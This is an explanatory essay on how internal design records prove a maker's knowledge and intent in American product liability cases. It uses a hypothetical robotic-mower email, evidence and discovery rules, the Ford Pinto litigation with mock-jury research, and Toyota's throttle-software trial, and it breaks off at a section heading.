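# Design records as evidence of developer intent in AI product liability disputes

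## When a developer's intent matters in product liability, and how documents prove it

Product liability law lets people recover money from the maker or seller of a product that injured them. In the United States it is mostly state law, developed by judges case by case, and lawyers now apply it to software and AI as well as to cars, drugs and ladders. In a lawsuit, the injured person (the plaintiff) and the maker (the defendant) argue about what was wrong with the product, whether that caused the injury, and very often what the people who built it knew and chose.

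Design records are documents that a company's staff write while they design, test, release or monitor a product, and that show what they knew, considered or decided. Arguments about the company's knowledge and choices rely on these records. Because only some claims depend on the maker's state of mind, a design record can decide one claim and have almost no bearing on another in the same lawsuit.

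In a hypothetical case, a company is about to sell a robotic lawnmower that steers by camera. Four months before launch, an engineer emails her manager that the mower failed three times in forty test runs to stop for a doll the size of a crouching toddler. She adds that a pressure-sensitive bumper would fix the problem, but fitting one would mean missing the spring season. The manager replies "ship it", and the following summer one of the mowers injures a child.

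### Defects, warnings and carelessness

Since the 1960s, American courts have held makers strictly liable for defective products, which means the plaintiff must prove a defect and an injury but not fault. The defect can be in the manufacturing, the design or the warnings.

A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, as when one mower in ten thousand leaves the factory with a cracked lens. Under section 2 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law that Open Casebook reprints, the maker is liable for that mower regardless of how much care it took or of anyone's knowledge or motive.

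A design defect is present in every unit of a product, so courts can't identify it by comparing the unit that caused the injury with other units or with the blueprints. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), the California Supreme Court set out two tests for design defects. Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground when the load seemed to tip. He jumped clear, and a piece of falling lumber hit him. The loader had no outriggers (stabilising arms), seat belt or roll bar. The trial judge told the jurors that a design is defective if it is unreasonably dangerous for its intended use, and they sided with the manufacturer by ten votes to two. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict because of that instruction.

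Under the *consumer-expectation test*, a design is defective if the product fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the *risk-utility test* (the California judges called it risk-benefit), a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Jurors may weigh how grave and how likely the danger was, and the feasibility, cost and drawbacks of a safer alternative. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the dangers. The judges put this burden on the manufacturer because it holds the technical facts. California courts still use both tests, as in *Demara v. Raymond*, a 2017 forklift case in the Caselaw Access Project. Many other states follow the Restatement, which requires the plaintiff to point to a reasonable alternative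 design that would have reduced the foreseeable risks.

Neither California test depends on the maker's state of mind. A company that took every reasonable precaution still loses if the jury, with hindsight, finds the design unsafe. The manager's attitude in the mower email is therefore irrelevant, but the email is still useful evidence because the engineer wrote down that a bumper would work and how much time it would take, which are two of the factors the jury weighs. The burden of proof also gives the company a reason to keep its own records. Without a design rationale, a written explanation of why it chose one design over the alternatives, its witnesses have to reconstruct the trade-off from memory years later.

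Failure to warn, by contrast, depends on whether the maker knew or should have known of the danger, since nobody can warn of a danger that nobody could have discovered. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), Carl Anderson, an electrician who had worked at a naval shipyard from 1941 to 1976, sued asbestos companies over his lung disease. The California Supreme Court held that makers facing such a claim may show the jury what science could have told them when they sold the product. The court also gave an example relevant to any developer that tests its own product. If the maker's tests find no risk but other scientists have found one, a jury in a negligence case might excuse the company for trusting its own results, but under strict liability the company is liable if it gave no warning. Justice Mosk, writing separately, thought the difference was often small in practice, because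 under either theory the plaintiff needs a danger that the maker knew or should have known of.

Negligence, the older claim, requires that the maker failed to take reasonable care and that someone was hurt as a result. The jury judges the maker's conduct, so records that show good faith count, such as a hazard review or a decision to delay a launch. But a bad motive is not enough for a claim on its own. In a negligence suit over HIV drugs, the plaintiffs alleged that Gilead Sciences had delayed a safer drug to maximise profits from an older one, which they conceded was not defective, as Knobbe Martens' *No Duty to Innovate* recounts. A lower court let the claim go ahead under California's general duty of reasonable care, but the California Supreme Court reversed by six votes to one in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2026). The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to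 Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers*, stresses that the court relied heavily on the fact that the newer compound had not finished large-scale human testing or won regulatory approval. It is an open question whether a software company could rely on the decision if it had held back a safer version that needed nobody's approval.

### The ladder of mental states

Lawyers roughly rank states of mind by how blameworthy they are. The least serious is that a maker *should have known* of a danger, meaning its staff missed something a competent developer would have caught. It is worse if the maker *knew* of the danger, and worse still if it showed *conscious disregard*, meaning it knew of a serious risk to others and went ahead anyway. The most serious is that the maker *intended harm*, which is very rare with products.

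The mower email is good evidence of knowledge, but whether it proves conscious disregard depends on facts outside it. The manager may have thought the failures were peculiar to the doll, a software fix may already have been in testing, or he may not have cared.

| Claim or remedy | Lowest rung that suffices | Usual standard of proof | Effect of good faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | None | More likely than not | None |
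| Design defect (California) | None | More likely than not | None |
| Failure to warn (strict liability) | Should have known, by the science of the time | More likely than not | None, if the danger was knowable |
| Negligence | Should have known, plus unreasonable conduct | More likely than not | Helps, if the conduct was also reasonable |
| Fraud | Knew a statement was false, or was reckless about its truth | More likely than not in many states | An honest belief usually defeats the claim |
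| Punitive damages (California) | Conscious disregard, with despicable conduct | Clear and convincing | Usually defeats the claim |
| Crime | Depends on the offence, from gross carelessness to intent | Beyond reasonable doubt | Defeats many charges, but not all |

Plaintiffs' lawyers look for evidence of state of mind in large part because of punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish and deter. California's statute, in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3294*, requires the plaintiff to prove oppression, fraud or malice by clear and convincing evidence. This means roughly that the fact is highly probable, whereas an ordinary civil claim need only be more likely true than not. The statute's definition of malice, which the Santa Barbara Superior Court quoted in a recent ruling, includes conduct that the defendant intended to cause injury and "despicable conduct" carried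 on with willful and conscious disregard for the safety of others. So the family in the mower case must show more than a foolish decision, but they need not show that anyone wanted a child hurt. Other states set different standards, and Faegre Drinker's *Florida Courts of Appeal Scrutinizing Punitive Damages Claims* (2025) explains that Florida's is higher.

### Two things called intent

People in these cases use the word "intent" to mean two different things, which are easy to confuse. It can mean purpose, which is what the makers meant the product to do, or willingness, which is what they were prepared to let happen while the product did it.

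Purpose matters less in law than engineers tend to expect. The loader's maker argued that Barker had misused the machine on steep ground for which it was unsuited. The California Supreme Court objected to the jury instruction partly because it referred to the loader's "intended use", when a maker must also answer for uses it could reasonably foresee. A specification limiting the mower to gardens without children would be evidence of purpose, but it would not help the maker much, because the maker could foresee that children might wander into those gardens.

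Purpose does matter for manufacturing defects, which are judged against the intended design, but software fits that category awkwardly. In *Barker* the judges described a manufacturing defect as a difference from the intended result or from other units of the same line. A bug in every copy differs from the intended result but not from the other copies, so a lawyer could plausibly plead it as either a manufacturing or a design defect. The same question arises when an AI model breaks its developer's behaviour specification, the published statement of how the model is meant to behave. The specification is evidence of purpose, but it does not settle what risks the developer was willing to take. Evidence of that has to come from other sources, usually internal documents.

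### How a company can know something

A company can know things only through its people, so for most purposes courts treat what an employee learns on the job as the company's knowledge. An engineer's test results count as known to the company even if no one above her read them. Courts disagree about whether a plaintiff may combine what different employees knew, as when one knew that a mower's camera missed small objects and another knew that customers ran the mower with children outside.

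Under California's standard jury instruction, reproduced by Justia as *CACI No. 3947. Punitive Damages*, a company owes punitive damages only if someone senior (an officer, director or managing agent) acted with malice, knowingly employed an unfit person, or authorised or approved an employee's conduct. California courts reserve the term "managing agent" for employees with substantial discretion over corporate policy.

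Who sent and received the mower email therefore matters about as much as what it says. The family's case is weaker if the manager ran only a team of six, and far stronger if he forwarded the message to a senior officer who told him to go ahead. If the officer read the warning and let the launch proceed without replying, the case falls somewhere in between. The family could argue that the officer had ratified the decision, but the court rulings collected in Justia's *CACI No. 3946. Punitive Damages* require clear and convincing evidence of ratification too. The same instruction covers trials in two phases, in which jurors hear nothing about the company's wealth until they have awarded compensation and found malice, oppression or fraud.

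### One email's route to the jury

The family's lawyers get the email through discovery, the pre-trial stage in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and testimony. In federal court, Civil Rule 26 covers anything that is relevant to a claim or defence, proportional to the needs of the case and not privileged, even if it can't be used at trial. In notes that appear in the Federal Judicial Center's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, the committee behind the 2015 version recognised that an individual plaintiff may have very little information and the other side vast amounts. It thought it proper for the side with more to bear the heavier burden in such cases.

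The company's lawyers will look for a reason to withhold the email. Privilege keeps certain communications out of discovery, chiefly those seeking or giving legal advice, and an engineer's warning to her manager does neither. A related protection covers material that a party prepares in anticipation of litigation. It might cover a report that the company's lawyers commissioned after the accident, unless the company later waived the protection. If neither protection applies, the company can ask for a protective order under Rule 26(c). Such an order usually limits who may see a document but does not keep it from the plaintiff, which is one reason outsiders often first learn of design records at trial.

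Deleting the email may be spoliation, which is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to keep. That duty begins once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, which can be well before anyone files one. In federal court, Civil Rule 37(e) governs the loss of electronic data. It applies only if the company failed to take reasonable steps to keep the data and nobody can restore or replace it, for example from the engineer's own mailbox. If the loss harms the family's case, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm.

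Severe sanctions, such as telling jurors they may assume that the lost email was bad for the company, require a finding that the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. Allman (2024) calls this a standard of "specific intent". The rule's drafters reasoned, in notes published by the Federal Judicial Center, that deliberate destruction suggests the evidence was damaging, whereas a careless party may just as well have lost something that would have helped it. In *Borum et al v. Brentwood Village, LLC et al* (2019), a housing case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, an employee of One DC, one of the plaintiffs, deleted data after the suit began. The judge awarded the defendants some fees and costs, but found no intent to deprive them of the evidence and denied their request to dismiss One DC from the case. A company that loses a damaging email through carelessness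 can therefore end up better off than one that kept it.

If the email survives, the Federal Rules of Evidence, which many states have largely copied, determine whether jurors see it. Someone must show that it is genuine (Rule 901). It must also be relevant, which requires only that it have any tendency to make a fact of consequence more or less probable (Rule 401). The claims determine which facts are of consequence. If the family sues only for a design defect, the company can fairly object that "ship it" shows an attitude and nothing about the mower. If the family also claims negligence or punitive damages, that objection fails. Narrow claims can also help a plaintiff. Anderson went to trial on strict liability alone and persuaded the trial judge to exclude the asbestos makers' evidence of what scientists had known.

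The next obstacle is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Judges generally exclude hearsay, but the mower email easily avoids exclusion on that ground. If the family offers it only to show that the manager had received a warning, it isn't hearsay. If they offer it to prove that the mower missed the doll, Rule 801(d)(2)(D) applies. Under that rule, an employee's statement about a matter within her job, made while she held that job, is not hearsay when the opposing side offers it against her employer.

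A company can't use that rule to introduce its own documents as evidence of good faith, so it usually relies on the business records exception, Rule 803(6). Someone with knowledge must have made or supplied the record at or near the time, the company must have kept it in the course of regular activity, and making such records must have been its regular practice. A safety assessment (a document that identifies a product's hazards and judges how likely and how severe they are) from a routine review can meet those conditions, but a reassuring one-off memo may not. Rule 803(3), on statements of a person's state of mind at the time, could admit the manager's note that he thought the mower was safe, but only as proof of his belief, not of the mower's safety. Under Rule 803(7), if a company regularly logged its hazard reviews and the log has no entry for the mower, the family may offer the absence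 as proof that no review took place. If the family reads out one line of a thread, the company can insist under Rule 106 that jurors hear whatever else fairness requires.

Until December 1, 2026, an earlier statement that contradicted a witness's testimony generally counted as proof only if the witness had made it under oath. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) called this hearsay exemption very limited. An order of the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) ended the oath requirement on that date. The change matters little for current employees, since the family could already use their statements against the company. It matters more for a contractor, or for an engineer who spoke out after she had left and then denied it on the stand.

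Automatic logs raise fewer hearsay problems because the definition of hearsay covers only what people assert. The party offering a log can authenticate it by showing that the system that produced it gives accurate results. In December 2025, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) was seeking public comment on a proposed Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence.

Under Rule 403, the judge may exclude even relevant evidence if a danger such as unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value as proof. The word "substantially" favours admission, and evidence is not unfairly prejudicial just because it damages the company's case. The judge might exclude a crude joke further down the thread, but almost certainly not the test results. Rule 404(b) separately limits how the family can use records of injuries from the company's earlier mowers. They may not use them to show that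 the company has a bad character and acted on it, but they may offer them to prove knowledge or the absence of a mistake.

After the accident the company fits bumpers to every new mower. Under Rule 407 the family may not use that change to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect or the need for a warning. Justia's *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* includes the drafters' notes, which justify the rule largely as a way to avoid discouraging people from making things safer. The judge may admit evidence of the change for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or proving that bumpers were feasible if the company denies it. State law can differ. California's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's equivalent rule does not apply to strict liability claims.

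Timing matters for products that receive updates because the federal rule covers only measures taken after the injury in the suit. A comment that the Minnesota Legislature publishes with that state's version cites a decision that the rule does not exclude design changes made after the purchase but before the accident. Suppose the company releases a software patch in July. The family of a child injured in June cannot use the patch to prove a defect, but Rule 407 does not prevent the family of a child injured by an unpatched mower in August from doing so. The rule also does not protect the engineer's email, which predates both injuries. Courts have split on whether it protects a company's own post-accident analysis, as distinct from the repair.

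Defence lawyers worry about what jurors will make of such material. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, sketch two invented AI cases. In one, the plaintiffs show the jury internal emails, A/B tests (trials that compare two versions of a product on users) and side-by-side comparisons of what the company shipped and what was feasible. The three lawyers most fear the argument "They didn't have to design it this way", which they expect will lead jurors to substitute hindsight for engineering judgement. They advise companies, and they offer scenarios but no data. Still, the law makes the problem hard to avoid. A California jury is supposed to use hindsight when it weighs the mower's design, but not when it considers conscious disregard, which depends on what the manager knew on the day he replied. The same jurors may use the same email to answer both questions.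 Under Rule 105, either side can ask the judge to tell jurors which purposes they may use it for.

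## The Ford Pinto case and experiments on written cost-benefit analysis

The Ford Pinto was a small car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could burst in a rear-end collision. In a memo that later became notorious, Ford staff compared the price of a safety feature with the price of a life. The trial judge kept the memo out of evidence. The jurors who punished Ford saw crash tests, parts prices and a plan to delay a fix, which are fairly ordinary papers for a carmaker to have. Even so, people often cite the case as proof that a company should never write down a comparison like the one in the memo.

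### What the jurors saw

On May 28, 1972, Lilly Gray was driving a six-month-old Pinto on a California freeway with 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw beside her. A faulty carburettor float flooded the engine, the car stalled in the middle lane, and a Ford Galaxie hit it at between 28 and 37 miles per hour. The Pinto caught fire. Gray died a few days later, and Grimshaw survived with severe burns. He and Gray's family sued Ford for product liability, and he also claimed punitive damages. The plaintiffs won at trial, so the California Court of Appeal, in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), followed the usual practice of reading the evidence in the light most favourable to them. Its account is therefore the least favourable to Ford that the evidence supports.

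Ford was in a hurry to build a car that weighed no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. Stylists settled the shape before the engineers had done their usual studies. Because of that shape, the fuel tank had to go behind the rear axle, with only 9 or 10 inches of space to absorb a crash, and close to a housing whose exposed bolt heads could puncture it.

Ford crash-tested prototypes and two production cars, partly to see whether they would meet a limit on fuel leakage that federal regulators had proposed for 20-mile-per-hour impacts. The tanks punctured at 21 miles per hour. In Ford's tests of alternative designs, a tank with a rubber bladder inside held at 21 miles per hour, a Pinto with two added reinforcing beams passed at 20, and vehicles with the tank above the axle passed at 31.

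Protecting the Pinto's fuel tank would have been cheap. A shield between the tank and the bolts would have cost $2.35 a car, and a nylon bladder $5.25 to $8. For $15.30 a car, Ford could have added a stronger rear structure, a smooth axle, a better bumper and more crush space, which would have kept the tank safe when a car the size of the Galaxie hit the Pinto from behind at 34 to 38 miles per hour.

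Some of the prices came from Ford's own documents. In February 1971 its engineers estimated that putting the tank over the axle behind a shield would cost about $10, and that a tank within a tank would cost about $5. They were studying a different car, but Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash tests, testified that the figures applied equally to the Pinto.

The most damaging document was a report that engineers presented in April 1971 at a meeting chaired by a vice president. They priced a rubber "flak suit" for the tank at $4, or $8 with a second suit or a bladder, and recommended waiting until 1976 to add them. The judges quoted a passage that put the savings from the delay at $10.9 million, but elsewhere in their opinion they gave the figure as $20.9 million. Ford built Gray's car six months after the meeting.

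When read at length, the report is less sinister than that summary suggests. The engineers were planning how most of Ford's cars would meet a future 30-mile-per-hour standard. Seven new crash tests had suggested that moving the tanks was probably unnecessary, and the engineers thought further tests might show that extra structure alone was enough. They also wanted the designs to leave room for the suits and bladders. The judges still held that jurors could reasonably infer that managers knew of a $4 to $8 fix and put it off to save money. The long passage the judges reproduced would not have helped Ford rebut that inference, because the engineers didn't estimate how many people the delay might hurt or explain why the risk was acceptable in the meantime.

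Copp gave evidence that the papers lacked, testifying that Ford's top managers had approved the car to save money, knowing that the tank was vulnerable and that fixes were cheap. Two engineers had told him that they were worried about the tank but that management wouldn't change the design if it cost anything. His successor, testifying as Ford's engineer, admitted that the test results had gone up the chain of command. Copp also said that Ford had forced him to retire early for speaking out on safety. Ford attributed his retirement to absences and poor work, but the appeal judges thought the episode was relevant to management's attitude.

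Ford's attempts to show good faith failed. It offered accident statistics from Washington State to show that the Pinto was no more likely than other cars to burn people. The trial judge excluded them, and the appeal judges agreed, partly because the data covered so few Pinto fires. Ford also complained that it had not been allowed to show that its chief light-car engineer had bought a Pinto for his own family. The appeal judges found nothing in the record to show that Ford had offered that evidence.

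### The verdict and the meaning of malice

The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation, after deductions, and $125 million in punitive damages. According to the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, the jurors wanted a figure higher than the $124 million profit Ford had made on the Pinto. The trial judge thought the April 1971 report might also have given them a rational basis for the sum, though he did not say it justified one so large. He cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, in part because the original was 44 times the compensation. Both sides appealed, and the California Court of Appeal upheld the reduced award.

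Ford argued that "malice" in California's punitive damages statute meant a wish to injure someone, and that nobody designing a car for the mass market has such a wish. The judges held that Ford's conscious disregard of the probability of injury was enough, because otherwise a manufacturer might find it cheaper to pay compensation than to fix a defect. They attributed the malice to the company itself because two vice presidents with the authority to set corporate policy had known of the test results.

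Ford had a better argument about the trial judge's jury instructions, which referred to conscious disregard of an act's "possible results". Ford said this wording could make almost any design decision count as malicious, because almost any design has a safer alternative. The appeal judges conceded that "probable" would have been more accurate, but they let the verdict stand because the plaintiffs had argued that injuries were a virtual certainty. They also refused to require clear and convincing evidence of malice. California's statute now requires it, so the same plaintiffs would have a harder time proving malice today.

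The trial judge told the jurors to decide whether the tank was defective solely by what an ordinary consumer would expect, so they did not have to weigh the price of a bladder against the danger of fire. The California Supreme Court had announced its risk-utility test in *Barker* only two weeks before they began deliberating. The cost records mattered for negligence and punitive damages.

### The memo that priced deaths

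In upholding the award, the appeal judges wrote that there was evidence of "a cost-benefit analysis balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits". They do not appear to have meant the famous memo, which lawyers call the Grush-Saunby report after the Ford employees who wrote it. Copp was allowed to testify that Ford made such analyses, and Grimshaw's lawyer told the jury that there was plenty of documentation for this. The appeal judges excused the lawyer's remark because other papers showed that cost considerations had delayed safety features.

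The memo owes its fame to a magazine. In Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), readers learned that Ford had waited eight years to improve the car because of an internal cost-benefit analysis that put a dollar value on human life. A companion page, Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977), set out the figures, from which the sum can be worked through:

| Item | Number | Dollars each | Total (millions) |
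|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | 200,000 | $36.00 |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | 67,000 | $12.06 |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | 700 | $1.47 |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.53** |
| Cars modified | 11,000,000 | 11 | $121.00 |
| Light trucks modified | 1,500,000 | 11 | $16.50 |
| **Total cost** | | | **$137.50** |

The cost is almost 2.8 times the benefit, so on these figures the change isn't worth making. That result depends heavily on the value assigned to a life. If the other numbers stayed the same, the benefit would equal the cost if each death were valued at about $690,000.

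The table also shows that the memo was not about the Pinto, because the calculation covers 12.5 million vehicles and Ford was making about half a million Pintos a year, by Mother Jones' count. The law professor Gary Schwartz disputed the popular story in "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991). According to a summary of his findings by Overlawyered, a blog critical of American litigation, the memo concerned American cars in general and fires after rollovers, not rear-end crashes, and did not discuss Ford's liability in lawsuits. Ford wrote it in 1973, after Gray's death, to submit to the federal road safety agency as part of its objection to a stricter fuel-system rule. The $200,000 came from the agency's calculations, so the "benefit" was a saving to society as a whole. The memo also could not have influenced the design of a car that Ford had built two years earlier.

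The Pinto was nonetheless unsafe. The Center for Auto Safety reports that after the article and the trial, federal investigators had Pintos from the 1971 to 1976 model years crash-tested and found significant ruptures and leaks. One 1976 car lost all its fuel in under a minute after an impact at about 30 miles per hour. Indiana also brought criminal charges against Ford over a later Pinto crash, and the jury acquitted the company in 1980. Epstein, a law professor at the University of Chicago, described the steady adverse publicity before that trial. The trial moved to another town because Ford said it could not get a fair hearing in the first.

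### How mock jurors treat a written analysis

Researchers can't isolate the effect of a written cost-benefit analysis from real verdicts, because jurors see it alongside all the other evidence. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages over burns to people in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. The economist W. Kip Viscusi called it the largest punitive award ever in a personal injury case and attributed it partly to GM's explicit analysis of fire risks and the cost of design changes.

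Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested the effect directly by giving car accident scenarios to almost 500 people who were eligible for jury service. In some scenarios, the company had analysed the risk and cost of a safety improvement before deciding against it. Participants were more likely to award punitive damages in those cases. They also awarded more when the company's analysis had put a higher value on human life. This is perverse, because a company that values lives more highly will find more safety features worth their cost. Participants may have used the company's figure as a starting point for their own, which psychologists call anchoring.

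In a published reply, *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun found the result unsurprising given the uproar over the Pinto. He then repeated the popular version of the story, in which Ford rejected an $11 part for each Pinto because of a cost-benefit analysis. If a scholar writing in a law review believed that version, some of Viscusi's mock jurors presumably did too, and may have been reacting to it.

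Jurors who award more after reading a company's cost-benefit analysis may be applying the law reasonably well. The analysis proves that the company knew of the danger, and punitive damages depend on what a company knew. But this can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for larger awards against companies that placed a higher value on life in their analyses.

Judges seem to assess risk somewhat better than jurors. Viscusi (2000), in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, reported that state judges made fewer mistakes about risk than the jury-eligible sample and were less inclined to consider every risk unacceptable. This is consistent with *Grimshaw*, where the trial judge cut the punitive award by about 97 percent.

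Real jurors also deliberate. *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, Feigenson's review of a 2002 book by Viscusi and four colleagues, lists among the book's main findings that deliberation made awards both larger and more variable. The book drew on about twenty experiments with mock jurors and juries. Exxon paid for part of this research, and for that reason the U.S. Supreme Court declined to rely on it in *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008).

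### Judging a precaution after the accident

A second problem with a written trade-off is that jurors read it knowing the outcome. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested how much that matters with 76 Stanford undergraduates. In their scenario, a city had to decide whether to pay a drawbridge operator through the winter, when the river was usually frozen, in case ice or debris jammed under the bridge and caused a flood. One group heard the evidence as a planning hearing before any flood. The others heard it as a trial, after the city had declined to hire an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery.

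Both versions used a standard formula for negligence, named after Judge Learned Hand. A party is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) times the size of the loss (L). The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so hiring the operator was reasonable only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10 percent. Every participant heard from six witnesses and saw a memo in which the city's disaster commission warned of flooding and recommended considering a winter operator.

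Of the 25 people at the planning hearing, 6 (24 percent) would have hired the operator. Of the 51 at the trial, 29 (57 percent) found the city liable for not hiring one. About half the trial group also heard the judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to imagine other ways events could have gone. The warning made little difference. Of those who heard it, 56 percent found the city liable, compared with 58 percent of those who did not.

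Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledged the study's weaknesses. The participants were students who decided alone, and the trial groups received no instruction on the burden of proof. A trial may also make people more inclined to assign blame than a planning meeting does. The gap between the groups also does not show which was right, since people may underestimate dangers that have not yet caused harm.

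Later experiments had similar results. Reid Hastie and Viscusi (1998) asked people about punitive damages after an imaginary railway accident and found a strong hindsight effect. Judges were less susceptible to it than jurors. Strohmaier and colleagues (2021) found that people who knew of a bad outcome thought it more foreseeable and the defendant more negligent. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Lempert replied that Hastie and Viscusi's evidence did not justify changing the jury's role.

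Some use of hindsight is also rational. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, treats an outcome as possible evidence of how likely it was beforehand, and criticises courts for handling such evidence inconsistently. Suppose the city's experts had been evenly split over whether the yearly chance of a flood was 2 percent or 15 percent. The average is 8.5 percent, so the operator isn't worth hiring. If a flood comes in the first winter, the higher estimate becomes about 88 percent likely to be right, and the weighted average rises to about 13.5 percent. A juror who now thinks the bridge was dangerous is reasoning correctly. She makes a mistake only if she blames the city for not having known this, because negligence depends on the information available when the city decided.

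### Whether to leave the trade-off unwritten

Together, the experiments give a company some reason to avoid writing down its trade-offs. The Pinto case supports that advice less than its reputation suggests. Without the April 1971 report, Grimshaw's lawyers would still have had the crash tests, Copp's testimony and experts who could estimate the cost of a rubber bladder. Ford would have lost the only document in which its engineers explained why they thought the fix could wait.

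The law also calls for the comparison of risk and cost that mock jurors punish. Viscusi points out that this comparison is central to both negligence law and safety regulation. Ford's staff wrote the notorious memo as part of an argument with a regulator, using the regulator's own framework. California's risk-utility test requires the same comparison and puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer.

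Viscusi's scenarios were narrower than the advice people draw from them. In every scenario, the company had decided against the safety improvement, so the results provide little evidence about a company that did the analysis and then paid for the fix. In a real trial, a company with no analysis would also have to explain in testimony why it never did one.

In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, Viscusi (2015) argued that companies should keep analyzing risks, but with a much higher value on each life, and that the law should give them some protection when they do. He examined the faulty ignition switches that led to General Motors' recalls in 2014 and blamed a failed safety culture. He attributed the company's lack of systematic thinking about safety partly to the hostility that risk analyses had met in court.

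## Toyota's throttle software and missing engineering records

Ford lost the Pinto case partly because of its engineers' written records. In *Bookout v. Toyota Motor Corp* (2013), an Oklahoma product liability suit over a runaway car, the plaintiffs relied heavily on the fact that Toyota's engineers had never made certain records. It was an early trial in which a jury had to judge a product's software. The jurors found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard for the rights of others, although nobody could identify the exact bug that caused the crash.

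### The crash

On September 20, 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway in her 2005 Toyota Camry, with her friend Barbara Schwarz beside her, when the car would not slow down. According to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy highly critical of Toyota, she pulled the parking brake and left long skid marks on the exit ramp. The Camry crossed the road at the bottom and hit an embankment. Schwarz died of her injuries, and Bookout spent months recovering.

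Toyota blamed driver error. According to lecture slides by Koopman (2014), who had testified for the plaintiffs, Toyota's lawyer suggested that Bookout had pumped the accelerator, thinking it was the brake, and noticed too late. Before the trial, a Toyota spokeswoman said there were "no real-world scenarios in which Toyota electronics can cause unintended acceleration" (Claims Journal, 2013). Toyota had recalled other cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator or the pedal itself could stick, but neither recall covered Bookout's model year.

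### How the throttle could have stayed open

The throttle is the valve that lets air into the engine. In the 2005 Camry, a computer read the position of the accelerator pedal and controlled how far a motor opened the valve. The software on the computer's main processor consisted of 24 tasks, small programs that take turns running. One of them, known at the trial only as Task X, calculated the throttle angle and also ran the cruise control and many of the failsafes. A separate task drove the motor.

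The plaintiffs hired Michael Barr, a consultant on embedded software (software built into a device), to examine the code. In his slides for the jury, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, Barr described the alleged fault, in which a hardware glitch or a bug corrupts the part of memory the operating system uses to track its tasks, and Task X stops. The motor task keeps running and holds the throttle at the last angle it received, or at a different one if that number is corrupted too. Pressing or releasing the accelerator then has no effect, and the failsafes inside Task X stop too.

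Two backups outside Task X were supposed to help. One was a watchdog, a timer that resets the computer unless working software keeps signaling it. When experts shut down the 24 tasks one at a time in test cars, the watchdog reset the computer for only one of them, and 15 of the shutdowns went undetected in at least one test.

The other backup was a separate monitor chip, which could cut the throttle if the main processor failed to register a change at the brake pedal. But if the driver was already pressing the brake, even lightly, when Task X stopped running, the chip did nothing until the driver fully released it. In one test, a car with its cruise control set at 68 miles per hour sped up to more than 90, and no failsafe acted for 30 seconds.

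The theory's most vulnerable point is that it requires Bookout's foot to have been on the brake when the task died and never to have fully left it. Barr answered that many people who pump the brakes do not fully release the pedal. Cummings (2017), in *Why every embedded software developer should care about the Toyota verdict*, called the theory technically flawed and the verdict wrong. Cummings develops embedded software and has done work for several carmakers.

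### Source code as a design record

Source code is the version of a program that people write and read. It is an unusual design record because it is the design itself, while an email or a test report only describes the product. A company therefore can't dismiss code as one engineer's opinion. However, code usually shows what programmers decided but not why.

Toyota closely guarded its throttle source code. In *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*, Barr (2013) described leading a team of seven engineers who read the code in a secure room in Maryland from January 2012. Guards stopped anyone from carrying paper in or out. A federal judge handling related lawsuits had limited access to 12 experts. He refused to add Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor whom the Oklahoma plaintiffs called to assess Toyota's engineering process. Koopman therefore criticised code he had never seen,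 using summaries by Barr and by NASA, which had studied Toyota's electronics for the government. The trial judge, Patricia Parrish, allowed this because experts may rely on other experts' work.

The plaintiffs had some strong evidence from the code. Barr found that Toyota's engineers had stored second copies of many important numbers so that the software could detect corruption, but had not done so for the throttle angle or the operating system's own data about its tasks. The second copies show that the engineers knew memory corruption was a danger. The code does not show whether they left the other data unprotected by choice or by oversight, and that difference matters a great deal to a jury deciding what Toyota knew.

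Barr also compared the Camry with other Toyotas. The cheaper 2005 Corolla checked for an overflow of working memory that the Camry did not check for, and the 2005 Prius had a better watchdog, so Toyota could hardly argue that such features were impractical. Barr put the cost of a better check on the monitor chip at $0.00 a car, not counting engineers' time, because the chip already had the memory and inputs it needed.

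Koopman's evidence on the general quality of the code was weaker. Toyota's code had about 10,000 global variables (values that any part of the program can change), and Koopman told the jurors that the right number by academic standards was zero. Cummings then examined code from one of Koopman's own research projects and found at least 68 global variables in 8,552 lines. At that rate, a program the size of Toyota's, about a million lines, would have nearly 8,000.

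### The records Toyota did not have

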